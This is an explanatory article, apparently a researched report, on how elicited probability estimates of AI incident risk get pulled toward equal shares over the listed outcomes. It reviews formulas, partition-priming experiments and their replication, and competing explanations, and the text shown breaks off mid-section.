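# Flattening of probability judgements in elicited estimates of AI incident risk, and how to correct for it

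## What is an elicited risk estimate, and what does it mean for one to be flattened?

An elicited risk estimate is a probability that a person gives in answer to a planned question. Analysts ask for these estimates when they cannot get the probability by counting past events. The nuclear industry and the European Food Safety Authority both have procedures for doing so. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the aim as putting expert knowledge into the form of a probability distribution. Simply asking experts what they think produces predictable errors. One of these is flattening, in which people tend to spread probability too evenly over a set of possibilities, so that their estimates are too high for rare events and too low for near-certain ones.

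The estimates discussed here concern AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Each incident must be defined precisely enough that one can later tell whether it happened. For example, one could ask whether, in the next twelve months, an AI agent deployed by a named company will lose or leak enough customer data that the company must report it to a regulator, whereas "Will AI cause serious data losses?" is too vague to check.

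### Why people supply the numbers

An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but records of AI incidents are a poor basis for estimating frequency. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who worried that developers publicise their successes and not their failures. Many incident records also don't identify which tool was involved, or how much of the harm came from the AI system and how much from the people using it. Even a perfect record would soon be out of date, because the probabilities can change with a new generation of systems.

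Experts are asked to estimate AI risk because it is hard to measure by testing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes tests under conditions close to real use as intractable, and benchmark scores mostly show that a capability exists, not how often anyone will do damage with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025) therefore uses experts to translate levels of AI capability into probabilities for the separate steps of a risk scenario. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) cites limited data and rapid change as reasons for consulting a panel of 272 experts.

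An elicited risk estimate is a degree of belief, which Touzet and colleagues say analysts should revise as evidence arrives. A single estimate is hard to prove wrong, because an event given a 1% chance may or may not happen. With many events, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a judge is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

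These estimates matter because decisions may depend on them. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model their own risks and regulators compare the results with a tolerance threshold set in advance. In a related proposal that Jackson and colleagues review, crossing a threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. Estimates can also guide smaller choices, such as which step of an attack to defend first. Legislators have begun to ask for this kind of assessment. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

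### Equal shares as a default

Every probability question divides the future into mutually exclusive possibilities, and this division is called its partition. The data-loss question above has two possibilities, that a reportable loss happens and that it does not. Someone who knew nothing about the matter might give each a probability of 1/2. With *n* possibilities, the equal share is 1/*n*, which psychologists call the ignorance prior. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives the example of a competition with ten candidates one knows nothing about, each with an ignorance prior of 1/10.

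A question's wording can imply a partition without listing the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, contrast two questions about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day suggests two possibilities and an ignorance prior of 1/2. Asking for the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a prior of 1/7. The event is the same, so the two priors cannot both be right, and nothing about the weather favours one over the other. Assigning equal probabilities is therefore an unreliable default, even for people who know nothing about the event, unless they have some reason to think the question divides the possibilities appropriately.

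A risk estimate is flattened when the stated probabilities are closer to the ignorance prior, which gives each outcome an equal share, than the judge's evidence supports. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that a typical judge starts from equal shares and adjusts them too little to reflect what they know. They found that the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject but persisted even among leading decision analysts, so AI specialists may not be immune.

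### Two formulas and one worked question

Two simple formulas describe flattening. Both start from the underlying probability, which is the one the judge's evidence supports, and have a single parameter, the flattening weight α. The judge states the underlying probability when α = 0 and the ignorance prior, whatever the evidence, when α = 1.

The linear form is a weighted average:

stated probability = (1 − α) × underlying probability + α/*n*

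*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) proposed a model of this kind for people's probability judgements. *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* (Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski, 2021) applies the same equation in game theory, to attackers who watch a defender's routine and perceive its probabilities as more even than they are.

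The odds form does its mixing on odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not:

stated odds = (ignorance-prior odds)^α × (underlying odds)^(1 − α)

Suppose that the evidence supports a 1% chance of a reportable data loss, and that α is 0.1. This value is for illustration only.

In the linear form, a judge who gives nine tenths of the weight to the underlying 1% and one tenth to the ignorance prior of 50% states 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%, nearly six times what the evidence supports.

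In the odds form, the underlying odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. The ignorance-prior odds are 1 to 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so they drop out of the calculation. Raising 0.0101 to the power 0.9 gives odds of about 0.0160, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

Suppose the analyst instead lists five possibilities for the most serious outcome of the year: no failure, a failure that staff catch in time, damage to the company's own records only, a loss of customer data too small to report, and a reportable loss. The evidence still supports 1% for a reportable loss, but its equal share has fallen from 50% to 20%. The linear form now gives 0.9% + 2% = 2.9%, about half the earlier answer. In the odds form, the ignorance-prior odds are now 1 to 4, and the answer falls from 1.6% to about 1.4%. When an event's estimated probability changes only because the possibilities were divided differently,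 the change is called partition dependence.

The table gives stated probabilities for other starting points, with α at 0.1 throughout.

| Underlying probability | Two possibilities, linear | Two possibilities, odds | Five possibilities, linear | Five possibilities, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 23% | 22.3% | 20% | 20% |
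| 50% | 50% | 50% | 47% | 46.5% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 91.1% | 98.2% |

Flattening raises probabilities that are below the equal share and lowers those above it. The equal share, or ignorance prior, is 100% divided by the number of possible answers. An underlying probability of 20% would therefore rise in a yes/no question, where the equal share is 50%, but stay the same in a question with five possible answers. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so in their study flattening would raise any probability of catastrophe below 20% and lower any above it.

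Both formulas shift estimates in the same direction but by different amounts, especially for rare events. Under the linear form, no stated probability can fall below α/*n*, which here means 5% for a yes/no question. Low answers can therefore easily contradict the linear form. If a judge answers 1% to a yes/no question, for example, their flattening weight cannot be above 0.02 on that formula. The odds form has no such floor, and it roughly doubles an underlying probability of 0.1%, while the linear form multiplies it by about fifty. If a regulator had set a tolerance threshold of 2%, the judge's stated estimate for that event would be above the threshold under the linear form and below it under the odds form, given the same evidence.

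For the same reason, a flattening weight means little without its formula. Turning 1% into 5.9% in a yes/no question takes an α of about 0.4 in the odds form, four times the value in the linear form. Using an α fitted with one formula in the other therefore gives a badly wrong size for the distortion.

A rule closely related to the odds form has a clearer rationale. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) models a person who wants to report something near their real belief but also to stay noncommittal. The report minimises a weighted sum of its distances from the belief and from equal shares. The resulting rule raises each underlying probability to the power 1 − α and rescales the results to sum to one. It matches the odds form exactly for a yes/no question, but for longer lists only when the remaining probability is evenly divided among the other possibilities. In the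 five-way example, if "no failure" had 96% and every other outcome 1%, Suleymanov's rule would give a reportable loss 1.5%, compared with 1.4% under the odds form.

### Anchors, overconfidence and honest doubt

Karwowski and colleagues call the linear form "Anchoring Theory", a name that can be confusing. Anchoring ordinarily means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. Often that number is one the judge was shown before making the estimate. The ignorance prior is different because it is implied only by the structure of the question, and nobody shows it to the judge.

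An exercise that O'Hagan ran on ten training courses distinguishes the effect of question order from a pull toward equal shares. Participants gave the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. Each question had two possible answers, so the ignorance prior was 1/2 in either order, and a pull toward equal shares cannot explain the gap. O'Hagan acknowledges that the participants were not a proper random sample, but the pattern held across the ten courses, with one reversal.

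The two also call for different remedies. A supplied anchor can push an answer up or down. For example, an expert who has just read that an earlier panel said 0.1% may well go too low. The ignorance prior in a yes/no question pushes every underlying probability below 50% upward. An analyst can remove the earlier panel's figure from the briefing, but any question they ask will have a partition. Both effects go by the same name, but they may or may not come from the same mental process.

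Overconfidence is a separate problem from flattening. The usual evidence for it comes from studies that ask people for intervals they are 95% sure contain the true value. In some of these studies, as few as 65% of the intervals do. When people estimate the probability of an event, the equivalent error is giving an answer too close to 0 or 100%, which in the odds form would mean a negative α. With α at −0.1, an underlying 1% would come out at about 0.6%. A group can show both overconfidence and flattening. For example, the same expert might give far too narrow a range for the cost of a data loss and then spread probability too evenly over a list of outcomes.

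Honest uncertainty is harder to distinguish from flattening, because it too can put an answer near the equal share. If the evidence supports 40%, an answer of 40% is not flattened, however cautious it looks. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as starting with equal weight on each of *n* alternatives and then drawing a limited number of mental samples, so the fewer samples they have, the closer their estimates stay to 1/*n*. In this model, staying close is a fairly sensible response to thin evidence. The difference between uncertainty and flattening shows when an analyst divides the same future in another way. A judge whose evidence supports 15% for a reportable loss should say 15% whether the analyst lists two outcomes or five, provided the longer list adds no new information. If the answer changes, it depends partly on the list.

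### The underlying probability can be wrong

The underlying probability is the one the judge's evidence supports, but it can still be wrong, because the evidence may be poor or the judge may have misread it. Suleymanov's analysis of an earlier experiment shows how this can happen even where the correct answers are known. Students in that experiment gave probabilities for the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. After Suleymanov used the model to remove the pull toward equal shares, the recovered beliefs were close to the true probabilities but still too high for exactly five heads and for the most lopsided results.

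Unlike a fair coin toss, an AI incident has no known probability against which to check an estimate. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panel's figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and this would remain true after correcting for any flattening. The correction could even make a forecast less accurate. Suppose the evidence available to a company's staff supports a 1% chance of a reportable loss each year, but 5% of comparable companies actually have one. A staff member whose answer follows the linear form with α at 0.1 will say 5.9%, which is nearly right by accident. A perfect correction for flattening would return the estimate to 1%, further from the actual rate.

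## Do stated probabilities move when the same possibilities are divided differently?

Experimenters test for flattening by giving two similar groups the same information but dividing the possibilities differently for each. A reliable gap between the groups' answers must come from the division. Most of the experiments described here found such a gap, although its size varied a lot and a few questions showed none.

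### Fault trees with missing branches

An early experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed college students a tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and wrote down how many delays each branch had caused, with the numbers adding up to 100. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the instructions and results in *Facts vs. Fears*.

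Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Removing a branch doesn't change the faults themselves, which then belong under "all other problems". The instructions told students that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other", and 46.8% under "other" and the starting, ignition and mischief branches combined. The group that never saw those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they put 14%. In the second shortened tree, the figure should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. The missing probability went to the branches still shown. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% in the first shortened tree.

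A follow-up study gave the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. In the 1978 paper, splitting one branch into two also made that type of fault seem more important, whereas adding detail to the tree changed the answers only slightly. The number of separate branches seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail on each.

Flattening predicts this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation. Someone who ignored all evidence and gave every branch the same probability would give a total of 57% (4/7) to the four branches of the full tree that should merge into "other". In the shortened tree, where "other" is one of four branches, they would give it 25%, a difference of 32 percentage points. The students moved by 33 points for the first tree and 38 for the second. Some of that movement probably comes from memory, since people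 don't think of causes that nobody has listed. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, found evidence for this in a later experiment.

The result matters for any list of AI incidents that ends in "other". If a company's staff estimate how next year's incidents will divide among data loss, fraud, biased decisions and "other", a low figure for "other" is weak evidence that unlisted incidents are rare.

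### One event, two wordings

Shortening a tree changes the number of categories and also removes reminders. Fox and Rottenstreich kept the reminders constant and changed only the wording. In the Sunday question, for example, they asked either whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day (the yes/no wording) or whether the hottest day would be Sunday (the which-one wording). Ding and Feldman reconstruct the designs and figures, which the original article reported only briefly.

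In the first study, 94 students gave probabilities for three events: a particular day being the hottest, a university winning its league's women's lacrosse title, and General Motors rising by more than any other stock in the 30-company Dow Jones index. Among the 53 students given the which-one wording, 49% of answers matched an equal share among the days, teams or stocks, compared with 19% among the 41 given the yes/no wording. Answers of exactly one half were less common with the which-one wording (8%) than with the yes/no wording (19%).

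The which-one wording does not lower people's estimates in general. Fox and Rottenstreich tested this with an event whose equal share is higher under that wording, the week's warmest day falling between Monday and Friday. An equal split gives 1/2 for a yes/no question, but 5/7, or 71%, for the which-one question, because five of the seven days are weekdays. The 42 students gave an average of 61% with the yes/no wording and 72% with the which-one wording.

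Two more studies tested the effect of wording, one with people who had some relevant information and the other with choices instead of stated probabilities. In the first, 73 students read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., whose prospective employer planned to make offers to 10 of 100 applicants. The median probability that K.T. would get an offer was 40% with the yes/no wording and 23% with the which-one wording. In the second, 144 students chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors was the stock that rose most that day, and some of them received what they chose. Among those who read the yes/no wording, 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% of the rest, a difference that was barely significant in a one-tailed test.

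These are small samples, and the last result in particular could easily have been luck.

### The replication, item by item

In 2024, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 American adults recruited online. They registered their analysis plan beforehand. Each participant answered every question, in random order, and saw only one of the two wordings throughout. Ding and Feldman used IBM instead of General Motors, which had left the index, and the University of Michigan instead of the University of Illinois, which no longer played in the lacrosse league. They also told participants that the league had seven teams.

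In each pair in the table, the first figure is for the yes/no wording. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the wording had no effect. The rank test compares the order of the answers, and the t-test compares their averages.

| Event | Equal shares | Mean answers | Median answers | p, rank test | p, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 23.8%, 15% | 0.013 | 0.003 |
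| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 20%, 15% | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 10%, 5% | 0.092 | 0.304 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 60%, 71% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 70%, 50% | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The weekday and job-offer questions clearly replicated, and the Sunday question replicated with a smaller gap. The lacrosse question replicated on only one of the two tests, and the stock question failed on both. The choice between $10 and a bet on IBM also failed to replicate. The bet was taken by 21.0% after the yes/no wording and 23.8% after the which-one wording, so the small gap was in the opposite direction to the one expected (p = 0.415).

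The effects were also mostly weaker than in 2003. The gap for the weekday question was 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 originally. For the first three questions it was at most 0.25, compared with an estimated 0.55 for the original three combined. Only the job-offer gap was close to its original size, at 0.40 compared with 0.47.

Ding and Feldman call the replication "mostly successful" because three of the four studies replicated. They acknowledge that their plan didn't specify how to count a study in which only two of three questions showed the effect. The FORRT replication atlas, a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Either label seems fair, since the effect is real in some settings but nobody can yet say with much confidence which ones.

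Both failures concerned share prices, so Ding and Feldman suggest that financial judgements may be less susceptible, but two questions about the same company are weak evidence for that. Participants also gave separate probabilities that each event would happen and would not happen. These generally added up to about 100%, but for IBM with the which-one wording they averaged 18.0% and 75.5%, a total of 93.5%. Under the linear form, the two answers must add up to 100% if the underlying probabilities do, so flattening alone can't have produced the IBM answers.

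Question order may also have affected the answers. Among participants who saw the stock question first, the averages were 21.9% and 13.9%. The rank test gave p = 0.004, below the strict threshold of 0.005 that Ding and Feldman had set for this check, but the t-test gave p = 0.047, which was above it. Participants who had already answered another question showed no gap. Ding and Feldman conclude that any order effect was probably very small. That is reasonable given how few people saw the question first, but it remains unclear whether earlier answers can hide an effect of the wording.

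For the bet, the replication paid everyone a fixed fee, whereas some of the 2003 students received what they chose. Real stakes don't necessarily remove the effect, however. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2013 study by Colin Camerer, Ulrich Sonnemann, Thomas Langer and Craig Fox, *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, in which 192 people traded bets on financial, sporting and weather outcomes. Prices in such a market serve as probabilities, and they too depended on how the experimenters had divided the range of outcomes, so market forecasts can have the same problem.

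### The weights these answers imply

A gap between two groups is enough to calculate a flattening weight, even though the underlying probability is unknown. In the linear form, the part of the answer that comes from the underlying probability is the same for both groups and cancels when one answer is subtracted from the other, which leaves

α = (gap between the two answers) ÷ (gap between the two equal shares)

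For the Sunday question, the average answers differ by 5.3 percentage points and the equal shares by 35.7, so α is about 5.3/35.7, or 0.15. For the odds form, the same calculation uses log odds.

The averages from Ding and Feldman and from Slovic and colleagues imply the weights below, which neither group published. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the spread of the answers is known. The 2003 job-offer weight uses medians because the original article gave no means for that question. The odds column is empty for the fault trees because their calculation adds several separate answers, so the odds form no longer cancels neatly.

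| Judges | What they had to go on | Question | α, linear form | α, odds form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 603 US adults | Very little | Sunday hottest | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.24) | 0.14 |
| Same adults | Very little | Lacrosse title | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.16) | 0.08 |
| Same adults | Very little | IBM rises most | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 |
| Same adults | Very little | Warmest day a weekday | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.63) | 0.47 |
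| Same adults | A letter and the number of offers | Job offer | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.43) | 0.23 |
| 42 students, 2003 | Very little | Warmest day a weekday | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 73 students, 2003 | A letter and the number of offers | Job offer | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 122 students, 1978 | Everyday experience of cars | First shortened fault tree | 1.02 | |
| 119 students, 1978 | Everyday experience of cars | Second shortened fault tree | 1.19 | |
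| 29 mechanics, 1978 | About 15 years in the trade | First shortened fault tree | 0.70 | |

The weights range from almost 0 to more than 1, but α can't exceed 1 if it is a share of the answer. So for the fault trees, α reflects forgetting as well as flattening, and those three rows shouldn't be used as estimates of flattening alone.

The table gives an α of 0.08 for the women's lacrosse question, but someone who knows nothing about the sport has little to rely on except equal shares, so their α should be close to 1. The weight is probably this low because the wording often failed to change how people divided the possibilities. Among those who read the yes/no version, 41% still answered within five points of 1/7. They had just learned that there were seven teams, and evidently thought about seven teams however the question was phrased. If everyone gave equal shares their full weight but the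 wording changed the partition for only one person in twelve, the formula would return about 0.08. A weight calculated this way therefore depends both on how strongly people favor equal shares and on how often the wording changes their partition, and it will tend to be too low when the wording has little effect on the partition.

Averages also don't show how individuals answer. Fox and Levav argue in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people given conditional probability problems (how likely one thing is, given another) typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, remove those that the information rules out and count what is left. Someone who does this reports a ratio such as 1/7 without blending it with another value. In the replication, 48% of those given the which-one wording answered the Sunday question within five points of 1/7, against 34% of those given the yes/no wording.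 Much of the shift in the average may come from a minority who switched from one ready-made answer to another. If so, the group's α of 0.15 describes almost nobody in it, which would be a problem for an analyst who wants to correct one named expert's answer.

The estimates also depend on whether they are calculated from means or medians. Using medians raises the Sunday weight from 0.15 to 0.25 and the replication's job-offer weight from 0.31 to 0.50. For the 2003 weekday question, the medians were 69% and 71%, which would lower α from 0.51 to 0.09.

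None of these questions concerned a rare event, which is the main limitation in applying the results to rare AI incidents. The smallest median in the replication was 5%. In this middle range the linear and odds forms fit about equally well and give similar weights, as the table shows. But in a yes/no question about a 1% event, an α of 0.15 in the linear form would turn 1% into about 8%, while an α of 0.14 in the odds form would turn it into 1.9%. Applying a weight from these experiments to a 1% event therefore gives a result that depends mostly on which formula is used.

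### Does knowledge protect against it?

Slovic and colleagues also report how professional car mechanics judged the fault trees. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics clearly had views of their own, since those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 41% of failures, compared with the students' 26%. Yet the second group put only 21.5% under "other", when the first group's answers implied 44.1%. That was better than the students' 14%, but with so few mechanics, the improvement may be partly chance.

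Fox and Clemen tested the effect of knowledge more directly. Their first two studies found partition dependence both for distinct events and for quantities that an analyst divides into ranges, such as a price or a temperature. Their third and fourth found that subject knowledge reduces this bias. Their fifth found that leading decision analysts still show it, even though they advise organisations on how to elicit probabilities.

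In *Between Ignorance and Truth*, See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006) controlled what participants knew by showing them a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, in which some attributes appeared more often than others. Participants then judged how likely each attribute was. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an equal split across the attribute's possible values. Participants who were more confident in what they had learned were biased less towards the equal split. That advantage disappeared when the questions made the equal split especially prominent, so question design can undo some of the benefit of experience.

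The weights in the table don't vary consistently with knowledge. The job-offer question gave participants more information than the lacrosse question but still produced a larger α. This is only weak evidence against an effect of knowledge, because the cue worked better for one question than for the other, so only comparisons on the same question are informative. Such comparisons are available for the mechanics and in Fox and Clemen's third and fourth studies, and in each case knowledge reduced the effect without removing it.

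It is less clear what counts as knowledge for an AI incident. A mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start, and that kind of experience with failures would help in dividing probability among the outcomes on a list. An engineer at an AI company may understand an agent's design very well but never have seen it lose customer data. In judging how likely each outcome is, the engineer could be closer to the students than to the mechanics.

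### Experts filling in a questionnaire

Most of these experiments asked people with no stake in the result a few isolated questions. Real elicitations often involve dozens of related probabilities, increasingly collected through an online form instead of an interview. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied that situation in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, using two sets of answers from experts. The questions were about continuous variables, which can take any value in a range, so the analyst has to choose where to divide that range.

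Their model extends the linear form. An expert working through a form is exposed to the equal shares that the question implies and also to their own earlier answers, which can act as anchors. Prava and colleagues call this second influence carryover and allow for two such anchors:

stated probability = (1 − α − β₁ − β₂) × underlying probability + α × equal share + β₁ × first anchor + β₂ × second anchor

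The weights are non-negative and sum to one. When β₁ and β₂ are zero, this is the ordinary linear form.

If the linear form leaves out the terms for earlier answers, the fitted α can change even when the expert's pull toward equal shares does not. In a made-up case, suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of a reportable data loss in a yes/no question, α is 0.1, and two earlier answers of 20% and 10% each get a weight of 0.05. The expert then states 0.8% + 5% + 1% + 0.5% = 7.3%. An analyst who knew the underlying 1% and fitted the ordinary linear form would put α at 0.13. If both earlier answers had been 0.1%, the expert would have said 5.8% and the fitted α would have been just under 0.1.

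Prava and colleagues used the model to estimate the size of each bias in the experts' answers. The order of the questions, and whether they appeared on one screen or separate screens, could change the size of the biases. Some anchoring remained even in carefully designed questionnaires, so they recommend using the fitted model to identify possible corrections.

This is the closest evidence to an elicitation of AI risk, because the judges were experts answering a survey. It is also a reason not to look for a standard α. If the amount of bias changes with question order and screen layout, a weight estimated from one questionnaire can't simply be applied to another with different questions in a different order. Several of the experiments with students and online participants also asked for a number of probabilities in a row, so carryover from one answer to the next may account for some of what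 the table attributes to equal shares, or some of what is missing from it.

If every expert answers the same questions in the same order, a high answer to the fifth question could reflect a pull towards equal shares, the influence of the fourth answer, or real evidence. Such a model can separate these only if the survey varies between experts, for example by giving half of the panel a different order or a different set of ranges, or if the model includes assumptions about the shape of the experts' beliefs.

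### When it is reasonable to follow the list

One can object to treating the gap between the groups as an error, because the list is itself evidence. Whoever drew the fault tree presumably knew something about cars and gave each important system its own branch. A student who sees only battery, fuel and engine may sensibly conclude that ignition faults are too rare to list. On this view, the two groups had different information, so their answers should differ.

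The objection has some force against the fault-tree experiment, because the instructions described the named branches as the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, which was misleading when three of the six had been removed. It is weaker for the mechanics, who could check the diagram against 15 years of their own experience.

This objection is much weaker against the changes in wording. Everyone in the replication knew how many days there are in a week and learned how many teams and stocks were competing, so the phrase "the hottest day will be Sunday" told them nothing new about the weather. A participant could still take the phrasing as a hint about how to approach the problem, but such a hint shouldn't shift the probability that the hottest day will be a weekday by ten percentage points. Fox and Clemen also considered whether people were responding to what they thought the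 experimenter wanted, and concluded that this couldn't fully account for their results.

In the job-offer question, the "ignorance prior" of 1/10 is also the employer's planned hiring rate (10 of 100 applicants), so a good forecaster would start from it. The which-one wording moved people toward that figure and so probably improved their answers. Similarly, in the Sunday question, 1/7 is a more sensible starting point than 1/2 for anyone without a forecast. A gap between two groups proves that at least one is off, but not which one. In these cases the yes/no wording looks worse, and unfortunately it is also the natural way to ask whether an AI incident will happen.

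Even when it is reasonable for an expert to take cues from how a list is divided, the resulting estimate can mislead the analyst. Suppose a risk team splits "AI agent causes a data loss" into four lines because four departments will each handle one of them, and gives "AI agent makes an unauthorised payment" a single line. An outside expert may take the four lines as a sign that the company has had trouble with data losses, and raise the estimate. The team then treats the higher figure as independent expert opinion, although part of it came from the layout of their own form.

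## Is anchoring the cause, or do error and caution produce the same pattern?

The partition experiments show that people's answers often move toward equal shares, but they don't show why. The anchoring explanation is that judges start at the equal share and adjust too little. But judges may also make random errors, rely on a prior because they have little evidence, or hedge because they doubt their own reasoning. Each of these can turn an underlying 1% into a higher stated figure, so we can't tell from a flattened answer alone what caused it.

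### Several routes from 1% to 5.9%

Jaspersen and Ragin (2022), in *A Model of Anchoring and Adjustment for Decision-Making under Risk*, give the anchoring explanation a formula. Their subject is how people value gambles. Someone offered a 70% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $10 first treats the two outcomes as equally likely, which gives a value of $30. They then notice that $50 is the likelier outcome and adjust upward, but perhaps only to $35, when the correct value is $38. Each outcome counts as if its probability were

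γ × actual probability + (1 − γ)/*n*

where γ is the fraction of the full adjustment that the person makes, here 5/8. This is the linear form with α = 1 − γ. With γ at 0.9, an underlying 1% in a yes/no question becomes 5.9%.

Random error can give the same result without any starting point. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that people recall past cases and count those in which the event happened, but misread each case with a small probability *d*. For a rare event, there are far more non-events to misread than events, so the mistakes mostly push the count up. The average estimate is

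(1 − 2*d*) × underlying probability + *d*

With *d* at 5%, 1% again becomes 5.9%. At 50% the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

Error can also enter later, when someone turns a belief into a number. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) models answers as true judgements disturbed by random error. Because a probability can't be below zero, errors around a low figure have more room above it than below. Suppose three judges all believe the probability is 1%. One reports it correctly, one reports odds five times too high, and one reports odds five times too low. Their answers are 1%, 4.8% and 0.2%, with a mean of 2% and a median of 1%.

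A Bayesian judge, who combines evidence with a prior probability, should stay close to the prior when evidence is scarce. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out one such model, the Bayesian sampler. People mentally sample *N* cases and add a prior that counts as β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. Their average answer is

(*N* × underlying probability + β) ÷ (*N* + 2β)

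With 18 sampled cases and β at 1, an underlying 1% becomes (0.18 + 1)/20, which is also 5.9%.

The fourth explanation is doubt about one's own reasoning, which Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, distinguish from uncertainty about the event. They propose that the average answer is

λ × best answer + (1 − λ) × default

where the default is what the person would say without thinking the problem through, and λ falls as their reasoning gets noisier. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Enke and Graeber (2019), derives λ as the variance of the prior divided by the combined variance of the prior and the noise. If the noise has a ninth of the prior's variance, λ is 0.9, and a default of 50% turns 1% into 5.9% once more. In a column on this research, Enke and Graeber give the example of Barack Obama, whose intelligence officers put the probability that Osama bin Laden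 was in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from 30% to 95%. Obama called it "50:50", which they take to mean "I don't know".

The explanations imply different results when the question, the judge's knowledge or the number of judges changes. The table uses the same underlying probability of 1%.

| Explanation | Five listed possibilities instead of two | The judge learns more | The analyst averages many judges |
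|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting too little | 5.9% falls to 2.9% | No firm prediction | The pull remains |
| Misreading recalled cases | 5.9% stays, or falls to 5.1% if answers must total 100% | No change unless recall gets more accurate | The pull remains |
| Error in reporting a belief | No change before any rescaling to 100% | Flattening falls if the errors get smaller | The mean stays too high, but the median may not |
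| Bayesian shrinkage | 5.9% falls to 5.1% or 2.9%, depending on the prior | The pull weakens | The pull remains, and is too strong if judges have separate evidence |
| Doubt about one's reasoning | 5.9% falls to 2.9% if the default follows the list | The pull weakens if the reasoning gets easier | The pull remains |

The 5.1% for misread cases comes from rescaling, because the five separate estimates would total 115% and dividing each by 1.15 lowers 5.9% to 5.1%. Random error can therefore make an answer depend on the list of possibilities even when nobody starts from equal shares. A Bayesian who adds one imaginary case for each of the five possibilities also gets 5.1% (1.18/23). One who spreads the original two imaginary cases over all five gets 2.9%, the same as someone who adjusts too little.

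Jaspersen and Ragin make no firm prediction about learning because they leave open what determines the degree of adjustment.

Averaging raises a separate problem for Bayesian judges. Suppose three judges have each sampled 18 different cases. Someone who combined all 54 cases with the same prior would answer 2.8% on average, but the mean of the three separate answers is still 5.9%, because each judge has applied the prior to only 18 cases. If all three had sampled the same 18 cases, pooling would add no information, and 5.9% would be the right answer given that prior.

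### What separates the explanations in experiments

Some of the pull toward 50% must depend on how people divide the possibilities, because misreading alone can't explain the experiments on wording. Misreading pulls answers toward 50% however the analyst phrases the question, but the which-one wording moved the average answer about the warmest weekday away from 50%, from 57% to 67%.

The working paper by Enke and Graeber tests how much anchoring contributes to the flattening. A computer chose one of two bags of coloured balls, with known probabilities, and showed participants one or more balls from it. Participants stated the probability that the computer had chosen bag A, and Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. In a second version, Enke and Graeber split bag B into nine bags with identical contents. This lowered the equal share for bag A from 50% to 10% without changing the correct answer.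 Seven hundred people saw the two-bag version and 300 saw the ten-bag version.

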